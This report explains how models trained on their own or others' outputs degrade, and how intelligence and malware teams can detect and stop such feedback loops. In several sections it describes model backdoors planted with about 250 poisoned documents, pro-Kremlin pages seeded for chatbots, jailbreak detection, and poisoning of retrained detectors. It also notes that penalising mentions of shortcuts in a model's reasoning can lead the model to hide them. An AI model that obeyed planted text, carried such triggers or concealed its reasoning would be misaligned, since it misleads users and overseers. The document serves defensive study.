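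Software cannot inspect a ship's hold, so the checker usually has only the file that the first model used. If the checker is another language model, it may also make the same mistakes. The effect on the training data depends on how well the checker separates true statements from false ones. Suppose a model writes 100 statements, of which 70 are true. If a checker accepts 99 per cent of the true statements and 1 per cent of the false ones, 99.6 per cent of the accepted statements will be true. In Qian's test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted incorrect items that the report mentioned almost as often as correct ones. At those rates, the share of true statements would rise only from 70 to 70.2 per cent.

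Checking reports for plausibility may worsen the loss of rare content. Le tested a filter that kept the sentences to which a model trained on separate human text gave the highest probability. After 12 generations, 2 per cent of the rare words remained, compared with 20 per cent without a filter. A reviewer who removes reports because they sound odd could have the same effect on rare threats. A filter that favoured rare words preserved 56 per cent of them, but perplexity grew 12.3 times instead of 7.7, so it also kept more nonsense.

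If an intelligence service trained a new model only on judgements that later proved true, the model would learn mostly about subjects that are easy to check, because the service learns the truth about elections and port calls far more often than about secret weapons programmes. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows that verification changes which kinds of cases remain as well as how accurate they are. It also finds that, even with a verifier that measures every error exactly, stricter checks could make a model worse if developers updated only part of it, because fewer examples passed.

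Verification also becomes harder as a service uses up the easy discoveries. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. In an invented example, a checker accepts 90 per cent of true findings and 5 per cent of false ones.

| 1,000 new candidate findings | True ones accepted | False ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Early on, when 300 are true | 270 | 35 |
| Later, when 10 are true | 9 | about 50 |

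The checker is as good as before, but most of what it now adds to the archive is false.

### How early reports can crowd out other explanations

Avestimehr and colleagues also studied what happens when each accepted output makes similar outputs more likely in the next generation. Suppose a model starts equally likely to explain certain voyages as smuggling or as ordinary trade. Analysts accept an early report with the smuggling explanation, and each retraining on the archive multiplies the odds of that explanation by 1.65. After ten rounds the odds are about 150 to 1, without any new evidence. The model might then never suggest ordinary trade, so analysts would have no chance to accept it.

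The remedy is to pull every new model part of the way back towards a fixed starting point, such as the original pretrained model. If that pull is as strong as the pull towards the previous model, the odds in this example never exceed 1.65 to 1. However, the model also learns more slowly from correct reports. The starting point must give some probability to the right explanation, because pulling a model towards it can't add an explanation it lacks.

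### What happens when several services share reports

Allied services exchange reports, so their models may learn from each other. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent such exchanges as a network and prove which models collapse, by which they mean having a much larger error than a model trained on the same amount of real data. Here is one of their networks, with intelligence services added as an illustration:

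| Service | What its model trains on | Result in theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | Inspectors' findings | Stays reliable |
| B | Only A's reports | Stays reliable |
| C | Only its own reports | Collapses |
| D | Inspectors' findings and C's reports | Collapses |

Service B has no inspectors of its own but avoids collapse because inspectors' findings reach it through A. Service D has inspectors but also takes in C's growing errors. A service therefore needs to know where its partners' models get their real data, as well as whether its own model has a supply.

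The proofs cover fairly simple statistical models that are all trained to learn the same thing. They also assume the original source is accurate. A fixed collection of false reports would be just as stable, and every model connected to it would learn the same falsehoods.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering the text may not remove everything a model passes on. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model (the student) picks up a trait from another (the teacher) through data that seem unrelated to it. They gave a teacher a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any list that broke a strict format. After training on the remaining lists, the student named owls as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before.

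Xie and Hu (2026) report in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that the effect also occurred with computer code and written reasoning, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models. The likely explanation is that two copies of a model store the same things in the same places, so training a copy to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher in other ways.

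A later study by Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect depends on a small number of words or digits where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect.

If an intelligence service retrained a copy of a model on port codes and dates extracted by an earlier, overly suspicious copy, the new copy could in principle become more suspicious too, even if every code and date were correct. Nobody appears to have tested this with intelligence data, and Xie and Hu say that researchers still need to find out whether such traits last through several generations. Building the successor on a different base model should prevent this, but the successor could still learn false statements that appear openly in the text.

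### When a model cites earlier AI reports

An old AI report can mislead a new model without retraining. Many chatbots use retrieval, in which software searches a database for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's instructions. The model's answer then draws on those passages and may cite them as sources.

| | Retraining | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| When a false report takes effect | After the next training run | As soon as it is in the database |
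| How visible the source is | Usually impossible to trace from the answer | The answer can cite the report |
| How to remove the error | Retrain without the report | Delete the report and every copy of it |

Retrieval is easier to correct, but only if somebody knows which entries are copies. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a ship carries centrifuge parts. The analyst then receives a report that would be twice as likely to appear if the ship carried the parts as if it didn't, which should raise the estimate to 18 per cent. If the search also returns four AI summaries of that report, and the analyst counts all five as independent evidence, the estimate rises to 78 per cent.

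Copies of a report may not look alike, so readers can mistake five differently worded summaries of it for five separate sources. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studied text that a fixed model rewrites repeatedly, and explains that this process, unlike model collapse, can increase the variety of sentences.

Intelligence officers use the term "circular reporting" for the human version of this problem. A well-known example is the claim that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger. In 2001 and 2002 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA of an agreement to sell the uranium. In October 2002 the US embassy in Rome received documents that seemed to show the deal, and in November a French official said that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency announced that the documents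 were forgeries. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, the United States learned that same month that the French assessment was based on the same documents. The WMD Commission found that the original reports to the CIA also came from the forgeries, so the three apparent sources were actually one.

In 2004, a British inquiry under Lord Butler found the government's claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa well founded, because it relied on intelligence other than the forged documents. This is a reason to trace each source separately, since one forgery does not disprove a claim that has independent support.

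The Niger claim took more than a year to pass between governments, and officials could eventually ask the French what their assessment was based on. A chatbot can produce a new version of a report in seconds, and if a summary leaves out the original source, the next reader doesn't know whom to ask about the evidence.

### Web pages planted for AI systems

Outsiders can also plant false material in the sources a model uses. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, warns that American military platforms that rely on web material could recommend actions based on synthetic content. Krohley calls for more reporting by people on the ground, but does not measure how often planted material changes an AI system's answer.

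The best-known measurements concern the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published millions of articles, apparently more for search engines and AI systems than for human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

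Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a study for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August. The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5 per cent of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8 per cent, mostly with a warning that the material was disputed. The two tests used different questions, and some of NewsGuard's prompts treated the false claim as true or asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. NewsGuard's figure is therefore a better guide to how chatbots respond when a user already believes the claim or wants to spread it.

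Alyukov and colleagues suggest that chatbots cite these sites mainly when there is little else to find. This is less reassuring for intelligence work than for well-covered events, because analysts often ask about obscure people and places, and a few planted pages could be most of what a search for them returns.

Planted pages can also enter training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model write gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase. About the same number worked for a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion, although the larger one had trained on more than 20 times as much text. The experiment did not test whether planted documents could make a model treat a false claim about a ship as true, which is harder than making it produce gibberish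 on cue.

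## What happens when security detectors are retrained on their own labels

The lasting harm from a wrong label is easier to measure in computer security than in intelligence, because analysts can usually find out later whether a file was malicious. Researchers can retrain a detector month by month on its own labels for an old stream of files, then compare it with one given the correct labels.

### Why detectors label their own training data

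Millions of new samples of malware (malicious software) appear each month, and labelling one by hand can take hours, according to Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*. In the Windows malware that Li and Bertino (2025) collected from March to December 2024 for *LFreeDA*, 27 to 50 per cent of each month's malware families had been absent the month before. A detector misses more and more of these new families unless it is updated, but the true labels needed to update it arrive late.

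Many researchers have therefore tried pseudo-labels, which are labels made by a model and treated as true. Usually developers keep only the labels to which the detector assigns a high probability, such as at least 95 per cent for either "malicious" or "harmless". The danger is self-poisoning, where retraining reinforces the detector's own mistakes. Suppose a detector gives a new spying app a 96 per cent chance of being harmless. The app is added to the training data as "harmless", and the next model gives it and similar apps an even higher chance of being harmless. Selecting high-confidence labels slows the growth of copied errors only if those labels are more often right than the rest.

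Retraining a detector on its own labels can also make a rare class rarer in the training data. Kozal and Woźniak (2023), in *Combining Self-labeling with Selective Sampling*, created artificial data in which one class was four times as common as the other. Their model labelled cases itself when its confidence was above 95 per cent and received the true label when its confidence was below 70 per cent. After about 800 steps, the common class was nearly five times as common as the rare one in the training data.

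### The Android detector that poisoned itself

In *DroidEvolver*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to update a detector without human labels. They trained it on 6,286 Android apps from 2011 and let it update itself while it classified 57,539 newer ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, started at 95 per cent and fell by only about 1 per cent a year over the next five years.

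Two years later, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, removed sources of bias from that experiment, and DroidEvolver quickly began to poison itself. One problem, according to Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) in *ADAPT*, was that the original collection of apps had an unrealistically high share of malware. About half of its apps were malicious, compared with about 7 per cent in a collection that Alam and colleagues used. As in the earlier shipping examples, false alarms make up more of the "malware" labels when malware is rarer. If a detector caught 90 per cent of malware and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless apps, about 2 per cent of its "malware" labels would be wrong in the first collection and nearly a quarter in the second.

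Kan and colleagues proposed a more robust version, DroidEvolver++, but it didn't solve the problem. *MORPH* (2024) reports that DroidEvolver++'s self-updates lowered its F1 score by 2.65 per cent compared with not updating it. When Alam and colleagues tested DroidEvolver++ on two Windows datasets and one of PDF files, it wrongly flagged 15 to 25 per cent of harmless files. On one of the Windows datasets, another self-updating method flagged 92 per cent of harmless files, compared with 3.5 per cent for a similar model that was never retrained.

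### How far better filtering helps

ADAPT, the method Alam and colleagues developed, retrains a detector every month on the original human-labelled files plus its own selected labels. It has three safeguards:

- It sets separate confidence thresholds for the two labels, because malware changes faster than harmless software. In one Android collection, the starting thresholds were 96 to 98 per cent for "harmless" and 63 to 70 per cent for "malware". The method then adjusts them as the detector's average confidence changes.
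- It adds slightly altered copies of files to the training data, but only if the current model still gives the copy the original's label.
- It trains on blends of two files with blended labels, which makes the model less overconfident.

The table gives the share of malware missed by one type of detector, built from many small decision trees.

| Collection | Never retrained | Retrained with ADAPT | Retrained on true labels |
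|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2019–2021 | 65.6% | 56.6% | 41.2% |
| Android, 2012–2018 | 42.7% | 22.2% | 17.6% |
| Windows, 2019–2020 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Windows, 2018 | 11.4% | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| PDF files, 2012 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

ADAPT reduced misses in every collection, but where the never-retrained detector did worst, ADAPT still missed far more than a model trained on true labels. It did better than that model in one Windows collection, probably because the model wasn't trained on the altered copies or the blends. ADAPT also sometimes increased false alarms. In the older Android collection, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.0 to 2.3 per cent because the threshold for labelling an app as malware was low enough to include harmless apps. These labelling errors got worse over time, especially after four years.

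A few human labels can improve a detector more than thousands of pseudo-labels. In a separate test on the newer Android collection, Alam and colleagues added 50 human labels a month. The detector missed 48 per cent of malware when they chose the 50 apps at random and 29 per cent when they chose the apps whose classifications were least certain. Adding ADAPT's pseudo-labels lowered the 29 per cent only to 28. In the older collection, the pseudo-labels helped more, cutting misses from 16 to 10 per cent, but they also doubled the false-alarm rate to 0.8 per cent.

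LFreeDA, Li and Bertino's method, filters labels more strictly. It turns each file into a small greyscale picture and trains a model on both old labelled files and new unlabelled ones, so that the model relies on features the two groups share. It keeps the model's label for a new file only if the model is at least 95 per cent confident and the file resembles others with the same label. It then trains a second model on the files it kept, using a map of the paths each program can take.

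On the 2024 malware, filtering raised label accuracy from 79.8 to 88.2 per cent and kept 61 per cent of the files. For every 1,000 files, it removed about 130 wrong labels and 260 right ones, leaving 610 labels, about 72 of them wrong. The final detector was at most 4 per cent less accurate than one trained entirely on true labels, and about as accurate as an earlier method given 300 human labels. The harmless files had no dates, so the test had to assume that harmless software hardly changes.

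The filter discards files that look unusual for their label, and these may include the first examples of a new threat. Li and Bertino found that their method worked best with at least 244 examples of each class, and it did worse on a collection where some classes had very few.

### A detector that retrained itself successfully

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a chatbot's safety rules. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested jailbreak detectors on 3,900 such prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and never retrained missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later.

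Piet and colleagues found that retraining the detector every week on its own labels almost eliminated the problem. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the retrained detector caught 99.7 per cent of jailbreaks, the same share as one retrained on real labels. Without any retraining, the detector caught 95.8 per cent.

The result was much worse when they started with one week of human labels instead of a month. These are the detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent:

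| Retraining, after one week of human labels | On its own labels | On real labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Monthly | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |

Without any retraining, the detection rate was 95.5 per cent, so monthly retraining on the detector's own labels barely improved it. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, monthly retraining lowered the detection rate from 98.0 to 96.7 per cent. Piet and colleagues ran each variation only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the gap between real labels and the detector's own appears in every row.

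They also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about. Detection fell from 99.8 to 97.8 per cent. Uncertain cases are the best ones to send to a human, but they are also the ones the detector is most likely to mislabel.

The successful result may be partly due to how Piet and colleagues built the collection. They drew 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks from 76 templates, favoring those that were popular or gaining popularity on a website. Detecting repeated templates is easier than detecting attacks from someone who changes methods. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

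The self-trained detector was tested on two kinds of software-generated attack that were absent from the collection. Of the attacks that got a harmful answer, it caught only 10 per cent of one kind and 14 per cent of the other. A second method caught 51 and 79 per cent. It extracts the suspected jailbreak from a prompt, combines it with other forbidden requests and checks whether a chatbot answers them. This method doesn't depend on earlier labels because it tests what the prompt does.

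### Why the pace of change matters

A simplified example shows when retraining a detector on its own labels works. At first, the detector scores harmless files 0 and malicious files 10, and it labels anything above 5 malicious. As software changes, both scores rise by 3 points a month.

After one month the scores are 3 and 13, so the detector still labels every file correctly. Retraining on those labels moves the boundary to 8, halfway between the groups. A month later the scores are 6 and 16, the labels are right again, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

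If developers retrain only every two months, the scores will have reached 6 and 16 while the boundary is still at 5. The detector will then label everything malicious, and retraining on those labels can't separate the groups again. Starting with too few human labels can have the same effect. If they had put the first boundary at 2, harmless files would have crossed it within a month. If a new kind of malware scores 1 from the day it appears, the detector will label it harmless however often it is retrained.

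Real scores overlap, so real detectors usually deteriorate more gradually than the one in the example. But the example fits the jailbreak results. In those, retraining a detector on its own labels worked when it started with enough human labels and retrained before the attacks had changed much. With real labels, the retraining schedule hardly mattered.

### When antivirus engines repeat each other's mistakes

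Even the "true" labels in malware research often come from other detectors. VirusTotal, an online service, runs a submitted file through about 70 antivirus engines and reports each verdict. Researchers then apply a rule, such as labeling a file malicious if at least five engines flag it.

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, had 65 engines scan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. Six engines gave almost identical verdicts, day by day, on about 98 per cent of the files. If all six wrongly flag a harmless file, their votes satisfy the five-vote rule, although they may amount to only one opinion. As with the language models discussed earlier, agreement is weak evidence when errors aren't independent.

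Antivirus products can agree because one company owns several of them or licenses its engine to others. *MalDICT* (2023) lists 11 products that use the BitDefender engine to varying degrees. Zhu and colleagues found that some engines tended to change a verdict within a week after another engine made the same change. They caution that this doesn't prove copying, because both engines may be reacting to the same outside blacklist, one more slowly than the other. Joyce and colleagues examined 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016 and concluded that direct links between pairs of engines explain less of the agreement than researchers had thought. They also found that these relationships change considerably over time, so a list of related engines can go out of date.

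To check whether the engines were right, Zhu and colleagues disguised the code of two harmless programs, as companies sometimes do to protect their software. This produced 80 new files that they knew were harmless. Only about a quarter of the engines raised no false alarms on these files, but the engines raised almost none on 156 harmless files without disguised code. An engine can therefore look reliable on ordinary files and still share a serious weakness with most of the others.

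*An Analysis of Android Malware* warns that consensus among antivirus engines gives researchers a false sense that ground truth has been established. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool for naming malware families, partly addresses this by counting matching verdicts from engines with known links as a single vote. It can't correct for links that nobody has discovered.

### How attackers exploit scheduled retraining

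An attacker who expects a detector to be retrained can try to change what it learns to classify as harmless. Many defenders add recent files to their training data from shared platforms, where anyone can upload files. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) simulates an attacker who uploads harmless programs that all contain an unusual pattern. The defender correctly labels them "harmless", and the next model learns to associate the pattern with harmless software. The attacker can then add the pattern to malware to help it evade detection.

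Checking the labels wouldn't reveal this attack, because every label is correct. A smuggler could do something similar by sending legal cargo with the same unusual paperwork for a year, then shipping weapons parts with that paperwork. Attackers can also corrupt the labels, for instance by getting antivirus engines to flag harmless apps, which then enter training sets as malware.

Yang and colleagues tested a defence that pairs the malware detector with a second model, a drift detector, which picks out the files least like the training data, usually the top 500, for a person to examine. An attacker's malware has to get past both models. Some attacks that worked against the malware detector worked poorly against the drift detector, so the combination can be harder to beat than the malware detector alone. But the defender retrains the drift detector on the same files as the malware detector,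 so an attacker can try to poison it too. The simulation was a severe test, since every file added in retraining came from the attacker.

The self-training methods have weaker protection. Alam and colleagues say that ADAPT may resist random labelling errors but that defending it against targeted poisoning is still an open problem.

### What carries over to intelligence work

An intelligence service can copy a malware laboratory's retraining schedule more easily than it can obtain the true labels such a laboratory has. Kan and colleagues could expose DroidEvolver's self-poisoning because they had true labels for the apps it had misclassified. A service that retrained a cargo model in the same way might never learn what was in the ships the model had cleared, and the model's outputs would continue to match its own earlier labels.

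The service would also find it hard to tell whether it was in the good or the bad case of the jailbreak experiment. If self-training had reduced a model's detection rate from 99.8 to 95.6 per cent, an overseer would need about 67 independently verified threats to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one miss. Security researchers have thousands of verified malicious files, but a service with 12 verified weapons shipments would have only a 42 per cent chance of seeing a miss. A single miss also wouldn't show that retraining had caused it.

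Pseudo-labels are therefore safest as a stopgap between inspections, for common kinds of cargo whose true contents the service will soon learn. They are most dangerous for rare threats, where the service has few verified examples and an adversary has reason to change methods between retrainings.

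## How to detect and stop a feedback loop in a system already in use

A service that screens cargo has fewer true labels than a malware laboratory, so it has to trace where its labels came from and protect the few true ones it has. The steps below are in the order they are carried out. Numbers without a named source are illustrations.

### How to map the paths from output to training data

The team lists everything the model produces, such as scores, labels, drafts and summaries, and follows each item to every place that keeps a copy. It then checks whether any training job, search tool or test reads from that place. The labels database is an obvious path, but others are easy to miss:

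- An analyst pastes a draft into a report, which enters the archive under the analyst's name.
- A partner service summarises the report and sends the summary back.
- A reading tool logs which items analysts open, and developers train on the log.
- Another model grades the reports, and developers train on the grades.
- Planted test items stay in the archive after a test.

The next step is to test the map. Suppose the team picks 200 outputs at random from the last quarter, searches the next training file for their text and record numbers, and finds 46 of them. Of these, 31 came by paths on the map and 15 by a path nobody had listed. This suggests that about 23 per cent of the model's output is returning as training data. The true share may be higher, because a text search misses reworded copies.

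### How to mark where each label came from

Every label in the training file needs one of three marks.

| Mark | What happened | Where the team may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Independently verified | An inspector opened the container, or a source that didn't depend on the model settled the question | Training or testing, but never the same case for both |
| Human, shown the model's answer | An analyst studied the evidence after seeing the model's answer | Training only |
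| Model-made | A model produced the label, or someone accepted it without checking | Training, if tests show that it helps |

NGA labels imagery products to show readers that a machine did the work. A training file also has to record whether the analyst saw the machine's answer before giving their own, because seeing it can influence them. If old training labels have no such record, a cautious team treats all those added since the first model came into use as model-made.

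A blind test can show how much analysts' agreement with the model depends on seeing its answer. Suppose analysts who see the answer agree with it in 97 per cent of cases, while others who study 200 of the same cases without seeing it agree in 86 per cent. Seeing the answer may account for about 11 percentage points of the agreement. The first group could still be right, because the model may have pointed them to a detail that the others missed. The team would have to verify some of the disputed cases to find out.

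Developers can keep such records even for very large collections. *WeVisOne-VL* (Liang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-recognition model that a team at the Chinese company Tencent built from more than 100 million images with about 3.6 billion labelled boxes. The team records the source of every label so it can trace and regenerate bad ones. When the model disagrees with a label, reviewers investigate, and the label changes only if they find it wrong. Unresolved cases stay out of training. Other models produced most of the labels and people checked only some of them, so the team can use the records to trace a known error but not to tell how many errors remain.

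### How to freeze a reference set

A reference set is a collection of independently verified cases that the team uses only for measurement. The best source is a random audit, because a sample selected by the model would leave out cases it missed. The team should lock the set before the next training run and store it where developers can't read it.

If the monitoring set includes one report about a voyage, every other report about that voyage must be kept out of training along with it, or the model could learn the answer from them. Liang and colleagues apply this rule to near-duplicate images. They also don't use their monitoring set to choose thresholds, since adjusting a threshold to suit the test cases would make the model look better than it is.

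Running the old and new models on the same cases detects smaller changes than testing each on its own sample. Suppose both models get the same result on 267 of 300 reference cases, the old model alone is right on 24, and the new model alone is right on 9. The new model is then 5 percentage points worse. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 74 tests. With a separate sample of 300 for each model, a fall of that size, from 88 to 83 per cent, would occur by chance about once in 12 tests.

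A frozen set also becomes outdated, because it contains no smuggling methods invented after it was frozen. The team should therefore freeze a new set each year and keep the old ones.

### How to use a comparison model

The team next trains a second model in the same way as the one in use, but without the model-made labels. Training should start from a version that predates the loop, because later versions have already learned from those labels.

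The two models will agree on most cases, so the team learns most by checking where they disagree. Suppose the models assess 20,000 ships and disagree on 1,000. Inspectors search a random 100 of those and find that the comparison model was correct on 65 and the model in use on 35. At that rate, the comparison model would be correct on about 300 more of the 20,000 ships, an advantage of 1.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.6 to 2.4). A random 100 from all 20,000 ships would have included only about 5 on which the models disagreed.

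The comparison model was trained on fewer labels, which puts it at a disadvantage. If it still performs better, the model-made labels are probably doing harm. If it performs worse, the model-made labels may be useful, or the extra data may be hiding some damage. To separate the two effects, the team can train a third model on a random sample of the full file, with as many labels as the comparison model had. If the comparison model performs better than this third model, labels of mixed origin are worse than the same number of labels from the comparison set.

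Agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are right, because both were trained on cases that earlier models had picked for inspection. Both may therefore miss a method that no inspector has ever found.

### A worked example of detection

Over a year, a system's accuracy on routine labels rises from 91 to 96 per cent. In the same period, its accuracy in random audits of 400 cases falls from 88 to 81 per cent, or from 352 right answers to 324. The standard error shows how much the difference between two such audits would typically vary by chance:

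standard error = √(0.88 × 0.12/400 + 0.81 × 0.19/400) = 0.0255

0.07 / 0.0255 = 2.7 standard errors

If accuracy had not changed, a gap this large would occur about once in 170 pairs of audits. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 2 to 12 points.

Splitting the routine labels by their marks shows how the two results fit together.

| Mark | Labels each year | Accuracy last year | Accuracy this year |
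|---|---|---|---|
| Independently verified | 1,000 | 85% | 78% |
| Human, shown the model's answer | 3,000 | 90% | 97% |
| Model-made | 6,000 | 92.5% | 98.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 91% | 96% |

The model improved only on labels that it or its predecessor had influenced. It got worse on the verified labels, but they are a tenth of the file and barely affect the overall score.

A feedback loop would explain this pattern, but so could a change in smuggling methods that made the new cases harder. To find out, the team runs last year's model on this year's 400 audited cases. If the old model gets 87 per cent right, the cases are no harder and retraining made the newer model worse. If it gets 80 per cent, the threat has changed and both models are out of date. The team should also ask this year's inspectors to recheck some of last year's cases, in case they are stricter than last year's inspectors.

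A clean result is weaker evidence than an alarm because audits can easily miss a small decline. With a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, two audits of 400 cases each have about an 86 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 88 to 81 per cent, but only a 34 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 88 to 85 per cent.

### Other signs, and real changes that look like them

A loop can also reduce the variety of cases the model flags. One way to measure variety is to square each route's share of the flags, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. If four routes have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the flags, the result is 1/0.30, or 3.3 "effective" routes. If the shares become 80, 10, 5 and 5 per cent, the number of effective routes falls to 1.5. This drop may occur because the model is repeating its own earlier choices, or because smugglers really have moved to one route.

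Another sign of a feedback loop is that the model's confidence rises without new evidence. Suppose the model gave the ships it flagged last year an average probability of 0.70, and inspectors confirmed 70% of them. This year the average is 0.85, but inspectors confirm only 68%. To check for this, the team can run last year's unchanged files through the new model. If it gives the same ships an average of 0.85, its confidence has risen without any change in the evidence.

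| Sign | A real change that looks the same | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Flags concentrate on fewer routes | Smugglers have moved | Search random ships on the other routes |
| Stated probabilities rise | A new sensor provides better evidence | Resubmit old files without the new data |
| Analysts overrule the model less often | The model has improved | Have other analysts judge a sample blind |
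| Reports cite more AI reports | The service has lost a human source | Trace the citations to the original evidence |

None of these signs proves a loop exists, but they take little effort to track, and a team can use them to decide when to bring forward its next audit.

### How well tools detect machine-written text

A service can log everything its own models write and search for copies later. It can't do that for web pages or partners' reports, so it may want software that estimates whether a model wrote them.

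*SynthSentry* scores a batch of documents using three measures: the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models differ in how well they predict the text. The models tend to differ more on human writing. The score is the distance on these measures between the batch and a sample of text from before generative AI was common.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on how the user sets the threshold. With a target of 5 per cent, a simple method wrongly flagged 21 per cent of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical text. Setting the threshold on a separate group of 100 documents brought the rate to between 4.4 and 6.7 per cent for all six kinds of text tested. Most of that text came from templates, so real documents could give different results.

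Suppose 100 of 1,000 batches in an archive are machine-written and a tool catches 80 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would also flag 45 clean batches, so 36 per cent of its flags would be wrong. If the false-alarm rate were 21 per cent, about 70 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Intelligence reports follow set formats and repeat stock phrases, so a service would need its own sample of older reports to set the threshold.

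The evidence on detection is more limited. The tool's discrimination between clean and machine-written documents ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, depending on which model wrote the text, but each figure came from 12 documents of each kind. The largest of those models had 135 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. In another small test, which used repetitive hand-written templates instead of a model's output, vocabulary alone tracked the templates' share of the text slightly better than the tool's combined score did. The researchers had not yet compared the tool with established detectors such as Binoculars or tested it on text from several generations of models.

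Using all three measures is also slow. Applying them to a billion tokens (words or parts of words) would take roughly five to ten months on one processor core without a graphics chip. Running the language models only on borderline text would cut that time by about 62 per cent.

Deleting whatever the tool flags can remove good material. In one trial, 70 per cent of the text was filler, either repetitive hand-written templates or the output of a small language model. A model trained on the remaining text recalled the test facts as well as before until the researchers deleted 75 per cent of the batches. Recall then fell from 100 to 75 per cent with the hand-written templates, and from 88 to 63 per cent with the language model's text. The trial used only eight facts, so the exact figures mean little.

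The researchers warn that their tool is "not a security control", because someone who knows the three measures can write text that passes. It also can't detect whether a report is true. A service that deleted everything the tool flagged would lose accurate machine-written reports and keep false ones that people wrote. Such tools are best for choosing which outside material to trace first.

### Why a warning signal should not become a training target

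Training a model until a warning sign disappears can hide the problem instead of solving it. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, mentions a shortcut. The model may take fewer shortcuts, or it may take as many as before and stop mentioning them. The text will look better in both cases, so the developers can no longer use it to tell whether the problem is shrinking.

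The signs of a feedback loop can also become unreliable if developers train the model to remove them. If they reward a cargo model for variety, it can score well by flagging a few harmless ships on every route. If they train it to state lower probabilities, its confidence will look normal but its mistakes will remain. The team should instead investigate when a sign appears, correct the labels that caused the problem, and then check whether the sign goes away by itself.

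Choosing between models by their scores on the reference set is a milder form of the same mistake. Suppose developers test 20 versions on 400 cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 85 per cent. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 88 per cent by luck. The developers therefore need one set for choosing a version and a second, rarely used set for measuring the accuracy of the version they choose.

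### How to make old records expire

In late February 2026, a US missile struck Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the deaths at more than 150. Many people at first blamed AI, but Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed the people who maintain the target lists. They had missed changes visible in satellite images, such as new walls and a separate entrance, as well as public information about the school.

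The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a later investigation by the Los Angeles Times. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, which still listed it as a naval facility. The New York Times found that the images they used were seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

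According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude, running in the military's Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Neither article establishes that it suggested the school. Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify moving or unknown targets, and that the school probably came from a target list built up over decades. The available evidence points to poorly maintained data, but any model that read the school's entry or was trained on it could have repeated the mistake.

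An expiry date would have forced someone to look again. It has to be set from the date of the newest evidence, because otherwise each review of the old pictures would have renewed the entry. An expired record should stay in the archive, but nobody should be able to use it to support a strike or train a model until someone has checked it against new evidence.

The right interval between checks depends on how quickly sites change. If 3 per cent of sites change their use each year, about 19 per cent will have changed after seven years (1 − 0.97^7). A service that wants no more than 2 per cent of its entries to be out of date for this reason must recheck each one within about eight months. It could allow longer for a mountain tunnel than for a building in a town.

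### How to withdraw a report and what models learned from it

On 20 February 2026, the CIA announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantially revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds of reports written over the past decade, and an internal review led by Michael Ellis agreed. The CIA released redacted versions of three, which covered women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic.

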